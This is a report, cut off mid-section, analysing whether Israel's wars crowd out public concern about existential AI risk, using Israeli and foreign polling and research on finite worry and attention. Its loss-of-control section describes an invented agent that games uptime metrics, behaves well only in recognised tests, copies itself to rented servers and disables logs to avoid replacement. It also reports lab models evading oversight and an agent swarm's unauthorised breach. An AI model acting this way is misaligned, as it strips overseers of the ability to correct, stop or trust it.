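# Why war and national security crowd out existential AI risk concern in Israel

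## What is to be explained, and the setting in Israel since 2023

Existential AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's prospects. Some of the warnings come from the AI industry itself. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, a Californian non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In Israel, which has a considerable AI industry and has been at war for most of the time since October 2023, such warnings get little attention in public debate and have little influence on policy. One explanation is that the wars crowd them out. The Israeli academic Lehman-Wilzig argues in *The Real Long-Term Threat to Israel (and Humanity)* that the crisis with the country's neighbours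 "prevents us from seeing the real existential threat", which he takes to be AI. Whether he is right depends on what the threat is and on what counts as little attention or influence.

### Loss of control

Most warnings of extinction from AI involve loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Published definitions vary in strictness. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, counts only cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025)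 notes that this wording leaves room for recovery. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) uses the term more loosely still, calling a chatbot that slips past one of its own guardrails "technically a loss of control event". This report uses the strict sense, because Israelis would have little reason to worry about such minor failures even without a war.

Loss of control and existential AI risk overlap but are not the same. Humanity could permanently lose control and still survive, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes a range of such bad futures, up to complete marginalisation. An existential catastrophe could also happen without loss of control, if someone used an obedient AI system to kill everyone. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticises writers for often implying that losing control of AI systems leads to losing the ability to shape the world, without saying concretely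 how.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. In an invented example that meets all three, a cloud-computing company lets an AI agent, a program that takes actions on its own, run its data centres. The agent can execute code, open accounts and start new machines. Training rewarded it for good uptime figures, so it learned to pursue the figures themselves. The engineers plan to replace it, which would stop it from keeping the figures up. It therefore behaves impeccably in tests it recognises as tests, then copies itself to rented servers and switches off the logs that would have recorded the copying. By the time anyone notices, the copies are running on machines that nobody can list, and the engineers would have to turn off a network that banks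 and hospitals depend on.

That is loss of control, though so far nobody has died. It becomes an existential risk only if such systems can also manage without people. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, described that further step in a September 2026 interview with the news agency AFP, which The Times of Israel ran as *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. He said AI might one day act in the physical world without needing human beings, and then "one extreme could be the destruction of humanity".

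Researchers have observed some elements of loss of control in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot and ignored the coin. Other models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms, and in at least one study a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights. The same experts judged that the systems of the time could not yet bring about loss of control, and they disagree about whether any system ever will. Their evidence predates December 2025. In July 2026, The Times of Israel recounts, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out an unauthorised breach of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach met only half of the definition of loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop the agents.

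### Neighbouring worries

The term "AI risk" also covers several other dangers that are more immediate in Israel. Software can eliminate jobs while doing what employers bought it to do. Disinformation and misuse by an enemy, such as a forged video or an attack on a power company, also involve systems doing what their users want. Bengio and colleagues accordingly classify labour-market effects as systemic risks, and manipulation and cyberattacks as malicious use, separately from loss of control.

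Surveys do not always distinguish concern about AI misuse from concern about losing control of AI. Before the Israeli election of October 2026, the Geocartography Group, a polling firm, surveyed 1,005 internet users for the Israel Internet Association. JNS's *Quarter of Israelis may use AI to decide how to vote* reports that 48.2% of them had come across AI used to harm or defame someone. A respondent with that experience may tell a pollster that AI is dangerous without ever having thought about loss of control.

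Errors by military software are the hardest to keep separate from existential AI risk. Military AI is AI used by armed forces and intelligence services, from software that suggests targets to autonomous weapons. If such software marks the wrong man and an officer approves the strike, the man is killed, even though everyone in the chain of command could have switched the program off. The AI Now Institute's *Safety and War* treats such failures as the proper concern of AI safety, calling safety failures "a present, not future, AI risk". O'Connell (2024) goes further in *The machine does it coldly*, an opinion piece about AI that is already killing people, and calls the extinction scenario "palpably absurd". It is possible to accept the criticism of military AI without dismissing extinction risk, but the two views are often held together, so a person may be deeply worried about AI in war and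 quite unworried about existential AI risk.

Lehman-Wilzig illustrates the difficulty. He calls AI the real existential threat but rejects the idea of a takeover, because he puts the chance of AI becoming truly conscious, with a drive of its own, at close to zero. This objection fails because Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities by what a system observably does, without assuming consciousness. The agent that walked past the coin presumably wasn't conscious either. The danger he believes the wars are hiding from Israelis is therefore something other than loss of control.

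### Concern, salience and policy

"Little traction" can mean that few people are worried about existential AI risk, that few give it priority, or that the state does nothing about it. Concern is how serious a person says a danger is when asked about it directly. Salience is how high an issue ranks among a person's or a country's priorities.

A schoolteacher in a town near the Lebanese border who has read about the Hugging Face breach might tell a pollster that the danger of AI is 5 on a scale of 1 to 5. Asked what the next government should do first, she would name a shelter for the school, an end to her husband's reserve duty and an inquiry into the failures of October 2023. If she could give ten answers, AI might be the tenth. Her concern about AI is as high as the scale allows, but the salience of the issue is close to nil. A politician who builds the shelter and ignores AI is following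 her priorities.

Three Israeli research bodies supply much of the data on such questions:

- The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) is a security think tank in Tel Aviv that also analyses the state's AI plans.
- The Jewish People Policy Institute (JPPI), in Jerusalem, runs a regular opinion survey of Jewish and Arab Israelis.
- The Israel Democracy Institute (IDI), also in Jerusalem, studies democratic institutions and has a programme on democracy in the digital age.

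In the May survey for JPPI's *Israeli Society Index* (2026), 749 respondents separately rated their concern about four dangers to the future of humanity, and AI came last. Because respondents could give every danger a 5, the ratings do not show how they would prioritize AI relative to Iran or the cost of living.

To judge how salient an issue is, one has to look at what people mention when space is short. On 1 December 2026 Gadi Eisenkot, a former general who was trying to form a government, listed his bloc's aims as a state inquiry into the attack of October 2023, a stronger army, the repair of government ministries and "statesmanship" in the leadership. The list, reported in JNS's *Eisenkot says bloc agreed on coalition deals, will move to form government* (2026), does not mention AI. It also omits housing and health, and a short social media post is weak evidence about any single omission.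 Ynet's *Israel’s first AI prime minister*, an opinion piece from before the election, argued for AI as an election issue but conceded that it was a "quieter" agenda beneath the visible one. The piece presented AI as a source of military advantage, productivity and national sovereignty. AI may therefore become a higher priority without raising the priority of existential AI risk.

The same caution applies to the claim that existential AI risk is absent from state policy, which means only that Israel's AI policy makes no provision for loss of control. Such provision could include rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, or an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, or supports research on doing so. Israel has had a National Artificial Intelligence Program since Naftali Bennett's government.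 INSS's *Recommendations of the Nagel Committee* reports that the program received about one billion shekels for 2021 to 2027, a fifth of what an expert committee had recommended. The shortfall has drawn criticism, and JNS's *Israel playing catch up in AI after two years of war* expresses concern that Israel lost ground to richer competitors while it fought. The state has had some involvement with the subject of AI risk. It nominated a member of the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, and IDI reviewed their work, but the panel gave only technical feedback and its advice binds no government.

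### The wars and the election of 2026

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, attacked southern Israel, and Israel went to war in Gaza. The fighting spread to other fronts, including Lebanon. Israel fought a first campaign against Iran, called Rising Lion, in June 2025. A second, Roaring Lion, began on 28 February 2026 and lasted until 8 April, when a ceasefire brokered by Pakistan took effect. JPPI noted that the ceasefire was still holding in early May, while the army stayed ready for more fighting. In JPPI's survey, 60% of respondents thought that residents of the north would be unable to feel secure in their homes. At the end of November Eisenkot was still promising to destroy Hamas's military and political power in Gaza.

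The general election of 27 October 2026 ended in deadlock. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's bloc, which had held 68 seats in the outgoing parliament, won 53, Eisenkot's won 48 and the Arab parties won 19, with 61 needed for a majority (The Times of Israel, *With all votes counted, Netanyahu’s bloc has 53 seats, Eisenkot’s 48*, 2026). The president asked Eisenkot to form a government on 8 November, and lawmakers were sworn in two days later with no new government in sight (Scheer, *Israel's parliament sworn in as Eisenkot tries to forge a government*, 2026). Netanyahu stayed on as caretaker while his party and Eisenkot's held talks (Al-Monitor, *Netanyahu, Eisenkot parties end talks without deal on forming Israel govt*, 2026). Eisenkot declared the talks over on 30 November, after failing to agree with Netanyahu's party on the inquiry into October 2023 or on a conscription law. By 3 December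 he was preparing to swear in a government on 7 December (i24NEWS, *التطورات السياسية في إسرائيل لتشكيل حكومة 3.12.2026*, 2026). Meanwhile, the defence minister, Israel Katz, was calling for a unity government under Netanyahu, arguing that only such a government could act against Iran.

### The argument under test

Crowding out is the claim that one issue loses concern or salience because another takes the attention it would otherwise have had. Applied to Israel, the argument has three premises:

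1. Israelis are less concerned about existential AI risk than people in other countries are.
2. The security threats that Israel faces cause this difference.
3. Without those threats, Israelis would be more concerned about existential AI risk than they are now.

Premise 1 is a comparison between Israel and other countries, so a low level of concern in Israel is not enough to establish it. If people in Portugal, for example, are equally unworried, there is no difference between the two countries for war to explain.

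Premise 2 needs a mechanism. One candidate is the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that people can worry only so much, so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. A weaker hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, holds that attention is limited but people remain just as worried about dangers they attend to less. Attention certainly shifted in October 2023. VentureBeat's *As Israel goes to war, global AI industry faces impacts* describes how the war displaced the usual talk about AI on social media. But if only attention is finite, war makes existential AI risk less salient without reducing concern about it. Premise 2 would then be false, although a similar claim about salience would be true.

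Security threats might also crowd out concern about existential AI risk without exhausting anybody. A public that credits military AI with its protection has a reason to think well of the technology. A government under threat may turn to securitisation, presenting an issue as a threat to the state's survival so that security bodies handle it by exceptional means. It may then prioritise AI sovereignty (the state's ability to run AI on computers, models and energy that it controls) and treat caution as a way of falling behind. Securitisation does not have to favour speed, however, because a government could in principle present loss of control over AI as a threat to the state's survival.

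If the fighting holds down concern about AI, that concern should change as the fighting stops and starts. Israeli opinion about the war itself shifts within weeks. The share of JPPI's respondents with a strong sense that Israel was winning fell from 56% in March 2026, during the second Iran campaign, to 38% in May. JPPI asked about AI in its survey of 30 April to 4 May, about three weeks into the ceasefire, but gave no earlier figure for comparison.

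Premise 3 can be false even if premise 2 is true, although the two look alike. For example, the wars might be enough to keep concern low, but the economic weight of the technology sector, whose firms and employees have much to gain from AI, might also be enough on its own. In that case, peace would not make Israelis more concerned, because the second cause would remain.

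## How worried Israelis are about AI, against other dangers and other countries

No pollster appears to have asked Israelis and people in other countries the same question about losing control of AI, which would be a clean test of premise 1. JPPI asked only Israelis about threats to humanity, the main international survey that includes Israel is about AI in daily life, and the polls about human survival are mostly American. This evidence shows fairly clearly that Israelis are unusually enthusiastic about AI, but whether they are also unusually unworried about extinction is much less certain.

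### AI among the threats to humanity

In its survey of early May 2026 JPPI had Israelis rate each of the four dangers from 1, for no threat, to 5, for a very severe one. It counts a 4 or a 5 as a significant threat. The shares giving those ratings, in per cent, were:

| Danger | All Israelis | Jews | Arabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 84 | 85 | 80 |
| Influence of social media | 56 | 53 | 64 |
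| Global warming | 49 | 43 | 72 |
| Development of AI | 38 | 32 | 57 |

AI ranks last in both communities, but Arabs rate it much higher than Jews do, with 38% giving it a 5, against 14% of Jews. The gap is far larger than chance would produce in samples of this size. Some of it may come from the polling, since one firm questioned 547 Jews online and another questioned 202 Arabs, about half of them by telephone. Arab respondents also gave higher marks to social media and global warming, but not to nuclear weapons, so a general habit of giving high marks cannot be the whole explanation. Any account of the causes must explain why the two groups differ even though they live within range of the same missiles.

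Political camp makes less difference to concern about AI than to concern about global warming. The share who see AI as a significant threat is 26% on the right, 34% in the centre-right, 34% in the centre, 41% in the centre-left and 34% on the left. JPPI says concern tends to rise towards the left, to a limited extent, but the figure for the left does not fit that pattern. That figure deserves little weight because the percentages for left-wing respondents are all close to multiples of 1/32, which suggests that there were only about 32 of them. No Israeli camp has taken up the danger of AI as the left has taken up global warming, where the share runs from 21% on the right to 88% on the left.

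The 38% of respondents who were worried outnumber the 28% who gave AI a 1 or a 2. The most common single answer, given by 34%, was the midpoint, 3. JPPI takes this as a sign of ambivalence or caution, but it could equally reflect a lack of opinion. The published results for this question have no "don't know" category, so people who had never thought about the matter may well have chosen 3.

Respondents also seem to have interpreted a threat to humanity's future loosely. More than half of them rated social media a significant threat, and 28% gave it a 5, though hardly anyone expects it to cause human extinction. They were presumably thinking of something like harm to politics or to their children's attention. Many of those who gave AI a 4 or a 5 may likewise have been thinking of forged videos or lost jobs. The share of Israelis seriously worried about existential AI risk is therefore probably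 below 38%.

### A list of threats without AI

INSS's *Israeli Public Threat Perceptions Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring salience, because respondents had to choose, from 14 scenarios, the three most threatening to Israel in the next five years. INSS surveyed 921 members of the public in February 2026, before the second Iran campaign, and another 968 between 28 June and 2 July. In February it also surveyed 147 experts from research, academia, the defence industry and government. The figures are the percentage of each group that chose each scenario.

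| Scenario | Public, July | Public, February | Experts, February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent conflict between groups in society | 39 | 42 | 58 |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 39 | 40 | 16 |
| Large missile attack on the home front | 35 | 38 | 16 |
| Undermining of the state's democratic character | 31 | 34 | 67 |
| Prolonged war on one front | 27 | 23 | 10 |
| International isolation and sanctions | 26 | 21 | 44 |
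| Loss of US support | 22 | 21 | 37 |
| Undermining of the state's Jewish character | 19 | 22 | 5 |
| Large natural disaster | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| War with a regional coalition | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Lower economic productivity from demographic change | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Cyberattack and foreign influence online | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| Damage to infrastructure and supply chains | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Worsening effects of climate change | 5 | 6 | 3 |

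None of the 14 scenarios is about AI, although the survey belongs to an INSS project called "Existential Threats". The nearest is the cyberattack.

INSS drew up the list in a preliminary stage and validated it against the experts' answers to open questions. Its professional researchers of existential threats did not count AI among the fourteen main dangers to Israel, and the experts' answers did not lead them to add it. This is reasonable evidence that AI has low salience among security specialists, though some experts may have mentioned it. A researcher sorting the open answers into categories could have filed one about hostile use of AI under cyberattack, or dropped a danger that only two or three people named.

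The omission of AI gives no direct evidence of public opinion, since people could not choose an option they were not given. Even if AI had been listed, the five-year limit and the reference to Israel would have discouraged people from choosing it. Someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity around 2040, for example, could have picked Iran without noticing that AI was missing from the 14 scenarios.

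INSS offered climate change as a choice in its survey, but not AI. In July, 5% of the public put climate change among their three choices, and 1% called it the most threatening. Yet 33% thought its effects were likely to worsen within five years, and 35% expected high damage if they did. Two months earlier, 49% of JPPI's respondents had rated global warming a significant threat to humanity. Concern about the climate is therefore widespread in Israel, but very few people rank it among the top threats. AI worried fewer of JPPI's respondents than global warming did, so it would probably have done no better in the INSS survey, except perhaps by taking some of the choices that went to cyberattack.

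The dangers that rank high include domestic ones as well as military ones. Violent conflict among Israelis ties with a nuclear Iran for first place, and nearly a third of the public chose the undermining of democracy. Experts focused even more on domestic dangers, with 45% calling the undermining of democracy the single most threatening scenario and only 3% choosing a nuclear Iran. If other dangers are displacing concern about AI, they include Israel's internal conflicts, which peace with Iran would not end.

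The second Iran campaign, which fell between the two waves, also did little to change the public's choices. The same four scenarios led before and after it, and INSS found no statistically significant change in any of them. Prolonged war and international isolation gained a few points, while cyberattack lost three. The share who thought a cyberattack likely rose from 35% to 44%, but people expected less damage from one than before.

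### AI in daily life in 25 countries

The best survey for comparing Israel with other countries is the *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025) by Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Pew described AI to respondents as designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures, then asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. In Israel, 29% were more excited than concerned, the highest share in any of the 25 countries. Another 21% were more concerned than excited, 34% were equally both, and 16% gave no answer. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that the medians across all 25 countries were 16% more excited, 34% more concerned and 42% equally both.

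Only South Korea (16%) and India (19%) had a smaller share of people who were mainly concerned. That comparison leaves out people who are equally concerned and excited, who are a majority in South Korea. When both groups are counted, 55% of Israelis reported at least as much concern as excitement, the lowest share in the 25 countries. The share was 58% in India, 77% in South Korea and 88% in the United States. Many Israelis gave no answer, but Israel still ranks lowest when non-answers are excluded in every country. Its share rises to about 65%, some ten points below that of Nigeria, the next lowest.

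Israelis are less concerned than people elsewhere about AI in daily life, and neither of two obvious explanations accounts for the difference. The first is age. Among Israelis, 46% of those under 35 were mainly excited about AI, against 15% of those aged 50 and over. Older people were also more concerned in most of the countries Poushter and colleagues studied. Israel has a young population for a rich country, so it would look somewhat less worried even if Israelis felt the same as people their age elsewhere. But Kenya and Nigeria have much younger populations, and only 17% of Kenyans and 20% of Nigerians were mainly excited.

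The second is ignorance, but Israelis had heard about as much about AI as people elsewhere: 36% had heard or read a lot, against a median of 34%, and 18% had heard nothing, against 14%. More information might not have alarmed them either. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, a chapter of the same study, found that in many countries people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely to be mainly excited.

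Israelis also tend to trust governments to regulate AI. Pew Research Center found that 72% trusted their own country to regulate it effectively, a share exceeded only in India and Indonesia, and 70% trusted the United States to do so. Only 44% of Americans trusted their own country. Poushter and colleagues note that people who are more enthusiastic about AI generally have more trust in its regulation. Trust could therefore make Israelis less worried about AI, or enthusiasm for the technology could explain both their trust and their lack of worry.

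Pew's results do not measure concern about extinction. A programmer in Haifa who uses a chatbot at work and has had a raise since it arrived could tell Pew that she is more excited than concerned about AI and still believe that a later system might kill everyone. People who are enthusiastic about AI in daily life are probably somewhat less worried about existential risk, but Pew did not test this. The survey is also old for research on AI. Its interviews ran from 8 January to 26 April 2025, before the first Iran campaign and more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

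### Human survival in foreign polls

Unlike Pew, Quinnipiac University Poll asked US adults whether they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The pollster surveyed 1,202 people between 24 and 27 September, according to the Lebanese outlet Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.

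Much of the gap between Quinnipiac's 73% for Americans and JPPI's 38% for Israelis comes from how each pollster grouped the answers. Quinnipiac offered four levels of concern with no middle one, and its total includes people who were only somewhat concerned. JPPI offered five levels and left the middle one, which a third of respondents chose, out of its total. Including it raises the Israeli figure to 72%. In the strongest category, 38% of Americans were very concerned, while 19% of Israelis chose 5, the highest level. Israelis therefore appear either about as worried as Americans or half as worried, depending on which answers are counted.

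Another American poll had five levels, like JPPI's. The London firm Public First questioned 2,064 adults for the news organisation Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% believed AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none. The remaining 15% or so apparently had no view. Without them, the split from most to least worried is 20%, 24%, 31%, 18% and 8%, compared with 19%, 19%, 34%, 19% and 9% among JPPI's Israelis.

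The two distributions are very similar, but that does not show that the two publics are equally worried. Destroying humanity is worse than threatening its future, so an American who sees a significant risk is expressing more worry than an Israeli who gives AI a 4. Judged by wording alone, Americans would therefore seem more worried. But the timing may have raised the American figures. Public First asked its question just as employees of the AI company Anthropic were warning in the news that AI could kill everyone. A Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, found that 69% of Americans had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. JPPI's respondents had answered in early May, before any of this and before the Hugging Face breach. It is unclear whether wording or timing had the larger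 effect.

But Americans were already worried before September. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June, within a month of JPPI's poll. Of those voters, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. JPPI offered Israelis no statement that strong, and there is no comparable Israeli figure.

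Even a small change of wording may have affected INSS's own results. Between its two waves, INSS added the word "economic" to the scenario about falling productivity so that nobody would take it to mean fertility. The share choosing it rose from 4% to 12%, but INSS says it cannot tell whether the new word or the news was responsible. The foreign polls differ from JPPI's by much more than one word, so they can show that worry about human survival is common in the United States, but not how many percentage points separate Americans from Israelis.

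Not all the Americans who fear for human survival fear loss of control, either. When Quinnipiac University Poll asked which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. A Russian poll covered loss of control directly. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that the polling firm Russian Field and the science magazine Naked Science asked 1,800 adults online, from 3 to 6 November, whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. 18% said they were definitely justified, 41% said rather justified, and 31% said exaggerated. It is easier to call other people's fears justified than to be afraid, and the Russians were answering after the events of the summer. Even so, most respondents, living in a country at war, took the danger seriously.

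The evidence for other countries is thinner. Politico surveyed 12,407 people in six countries, and 72news.ru presents the national figures, such as 50.8% for Britain and 45.1% for Germany, as shares of people who see the risks of uncontrolled AI. The figures almost certainly measure support for a pause in AI development instead, because the American figure, 47.7%, matches the 48% of Americans who, according to The Blaze, wanted a pause. They suggest that Britons, Canadians, French and Germans have similar views to Americans on slowing AI down. The survey figures do not include Israel.

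The evidence supports a weaker version of Premise 1. Israelis are probably somewhat less concerned about existential AI risk than Americans are, given the enthusiasm that Pew recorded and the fact that only 32% of Jewish Israelis rated AI a significant threat. Nobody has measured the difference, and it may be small. The claim is more doubtful for Arab Israelis, 57% of whom rated AI a significant threat.

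A new Israeli survey about loss of control of AI could settle the matter. One may exist, but none from after September 2026 has surfaced. The AI research that Israeli newspapers reported in November was about everyday use and fact-checking. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israelis use AI for everything from medicine to news, but rarely fact-check*, nearly half of Israelis do not know that AI can generate incorrect information. The Yeshiva World's *Study Finds 78% Of Israeli AI Users Seek Medical Information* (2026) reports from the same study that 78% of recent users had looked for medical information with AI tools, while 38% of users check the answers against other sources. People who do not know that a chatbot can make mistakes are perhaps unlikely to worry about greater dangers from later systems, but the study apparently did not cover this.

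### AI among voters' priorities

Israelis and Americans look much the same in how they rank AI among other issues, which is easier to compare than how much they worry about it. In the poll that Jain presents, 6% of American voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but did not list it, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Jain thinks this is because the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives.

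The closest Israeli equivalent is the Israel Democracy Institute's *The Israeli Voice Index* (2026) for August, two months before the election. It asked what would most influence people's choice of party, and what would influence it second most. AI was not an option, so anyone who wanted to name it had to choose "other". Only 3.2% chose "other" in the first question, and 2.4% of those eligible did in the second. At most about 5% of Israelis could therefore have named AI first or second, and the true share is surely lower, because "other" covers every omitted subject. A closed list does discourage people from naming something that is not on it, and the American question was about issues in general rather than choice of party. Even so, it is hard to see in the Israeli and American figures a large difference that war could explain.

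A second Israeli survey provides similar but less precise evidence. In September, JPPI asked which issue would be decisive in the election. Security came first with 31%, followed by relations between the government and the judiciary with 19% and unity with 17%, according to Israel National News' *Nearly three-quarters of Jewish Israelis reject full Gaza pullout* (2026). AI is not among the answers the article reports.

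Americans rank some AI dangers high among their fears, but this doesn't show that AI is salient to them. Chapman University in California measures every year what Americans fear and how much. In Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the reporter David Brancaccio describes the latest results, from the spring. AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. The ranking measures concern, and respondents did not have to give up one fear to report another. The AI fears near the top were also about politics and the economy, not existential risk.

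When Quinnipiac asked voters in late September about the coming congressional elections, nearly three-quarters said they were more likely to vote for a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac's analyst, Tim Malloy, described the choice as between a candidate who wanted guardrails and one who wanted to press ahead. Described that way, the question includes no competing issue, so a voter who cares mainly about rent can favour guardrails without giving AI any priority. AI may still have become more salient in the United States since early June, the date of Jain's 6% figure.

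Few comparable rankings exist outside Israel and the United States, so it is too early to say that AI is a low priority everywhere. But the American results weaken the argument that war explains its low priority in Israel. Americans do not have to shelter from attacks, yet in June they gave AI about as little priority as Israelis could have given it in August. Israel's wars may take the top places on the list of concerns, but in peacetime other issues would presumably take them. The economy is already near the top. In the Israel Democracy Institute's August survey, 18.0% of Israelis said that a party's position on the economy and the cost of living would influence them most, and 17.7% said the same of foreign affairs and security.

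## Whether worry and attention are limited

War can crowd out concern about AI only if both draw on something limited. Psychologists have proposed that people have a limited capacity for worry, or for attention. Sociologists and communication researchers have studied how many problems a parliament, a newspaper or the public can deal with at once. These are separate claims, and some have much better evidence than others.

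### What might be in short supply

The finite pool of worry is the strongest of the claims. A cover story by the Association for Psychological Science credits the phrase to the psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, whose 1991 work is usually cited for it. They studied when people want emotional events to happen and found that people generally preferred to spread them over time. They explained this with a "renewable resources" model, in which coping with an event uses up an emotional capacity that is limited but refills. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), the psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to competing dangers, arguing that as worry about one risk increases, concern about others goes down, "as if people had only so much capacity for worry". If this holds in Israel, fear of missiles would make people less worried about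 AI, and their worry about AI should return some time after the missiles stop.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*, separately tested the weaker claim, the finite pool of attention, which holds that only attention is limited. Suppose a man who used to read about AI every week has spent the past month listening for sirens. Under both hypotheses, he may now read less about AI. The finite pool of worry implies that he would also rate AI as less dangerous than he did before the sirens, while the finite pool of attention allows his rating to stay the same.

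In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argue that institutions limit how much attention problems can get. They describe parliaments, courts, newspapers, television news and campaign groups as arenas in which problems compete for space. Each arena has a carrying capacity, such as the minutes in a news bulletin or the hours a committee can sit, and the number of problems it handles depends on that capacity, however many serious problems there are. Drama and novelty help a problem win space, and success in one arena tends to spread because people in each arena follow the others. A committee of Israel's parliament that spends its sessions on compensation for reservists has no time for frontier AI models, even if every member is privately worried about them.

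Jian-Hua Zhu, a communication researcher, proposed a stricter limit in *Issue Competition and Attention Distortion* (1992). In his zero-sum model of agenda-setting, an issue can rise on the public agenda only if others fall. Zhu applied the model to three issues that competed for Americans' attention around 1990 and 1991: the Gulf War, a recession and the federal budget deficit. When people may name only one issue as the most important, the shares naming each issue must add up to 100%, so a gain for one means a loss for others. Because this follows from the question format, studies have to test which issues lose and whether coverage of one drives out another.

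*A Study of Popular Concern About Global Warming* describes one way coverage could have that effect. Most people think little about politics, so when a pollster asks for the most important problem, they tend to give the first plausible answer that occurs to them. Recent coverage makes a problem more likely to occur to them, whatever its content. On this account, coverage can change people's answers by making a problem more salient, without making anyone less worried about anything.

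All these limits also apply in peacetime. War therefore explains the absence of AI from Israeli news bulletins and committees only if AI, rather than housing or the courts, would otherwise have had the space that war takes up.

### Farmers, terrorism and the pandemic

Weber's main evidence that worry is finite is an experiment she and two colleagues ran with Argentine farmers. Each farmer faced the same crop decisions in two scenarios, the second of which included a forecast of unfavourable weather for the season. In both, the farmers rated their worry about politics, the climate, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. With the forecast, worry about the climate rose and worry about politics fell, though nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

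The correlations could simply mean that different farmers worry about different things. The fall in worry about politics between the two scenarios is better evidence, but Weber reports no such fall for costs or prices. A farmer who has just read a bad forecast may also be indicating which risk matters most to the decision at hand, while still being just as worried about the government.

Weber also draws on public opinion after large shocks. She suggests that Americans' fear of terrorism after September 2001 reduced their concern about the environment and civil liberties. Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind* quotes her on that decline and another during the 2008 financial crisis: "We only have so much attention and worry to go around". She doesn't distinguish attention from worry in this remark, but the pandemic gave researchers a chance to study them separately.

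In *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), an early version of their study, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, analysed about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from December 2019 to August 2020. When COVID-19 cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but worried about them more. Coverage of unemployment and the economy rose along with coverage of the virus, presumably because the pandemic was affecting both. The published version, which covers the United States, Italy and China, reports more cautiously that attention to climate change fell while worry about it did not, and that there is "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry.

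A British panel study had similar results. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021), Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues questioned the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Three of the four measures of how serious people thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, seriousness for "you and your family", fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" dropped from 0.145% to 0.064%. Lorraine Whitmarsh had earlier found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change, so she is the second researcher whose later results count against her earlier ones. However, the questions were about how serious climate change was, not how afraid people felt. There were also large climate protests during the 14 months, which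 might have offset an effect of the virus, although only about 3% of the panel reported that they or a family member had taken part in either of the main movements.

Some researchers still read the pandemic as evidence for finite worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports that on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, even though more people were using Twitter. But posting is a form of attention, and someone who stops tweeting about the climate may be just as worried about it. A follow-up, *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), found that worry expressed in the tweets was negatively associated with the severity of the pandemic, most strongly in 2020 and less so in each of the next two years. If the wars in Israel work the same way, they displaced worry about AI most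 in late 2023 and have done so less and less since, with or without a ceasefire.

### Climate concern during the war in Ukraine

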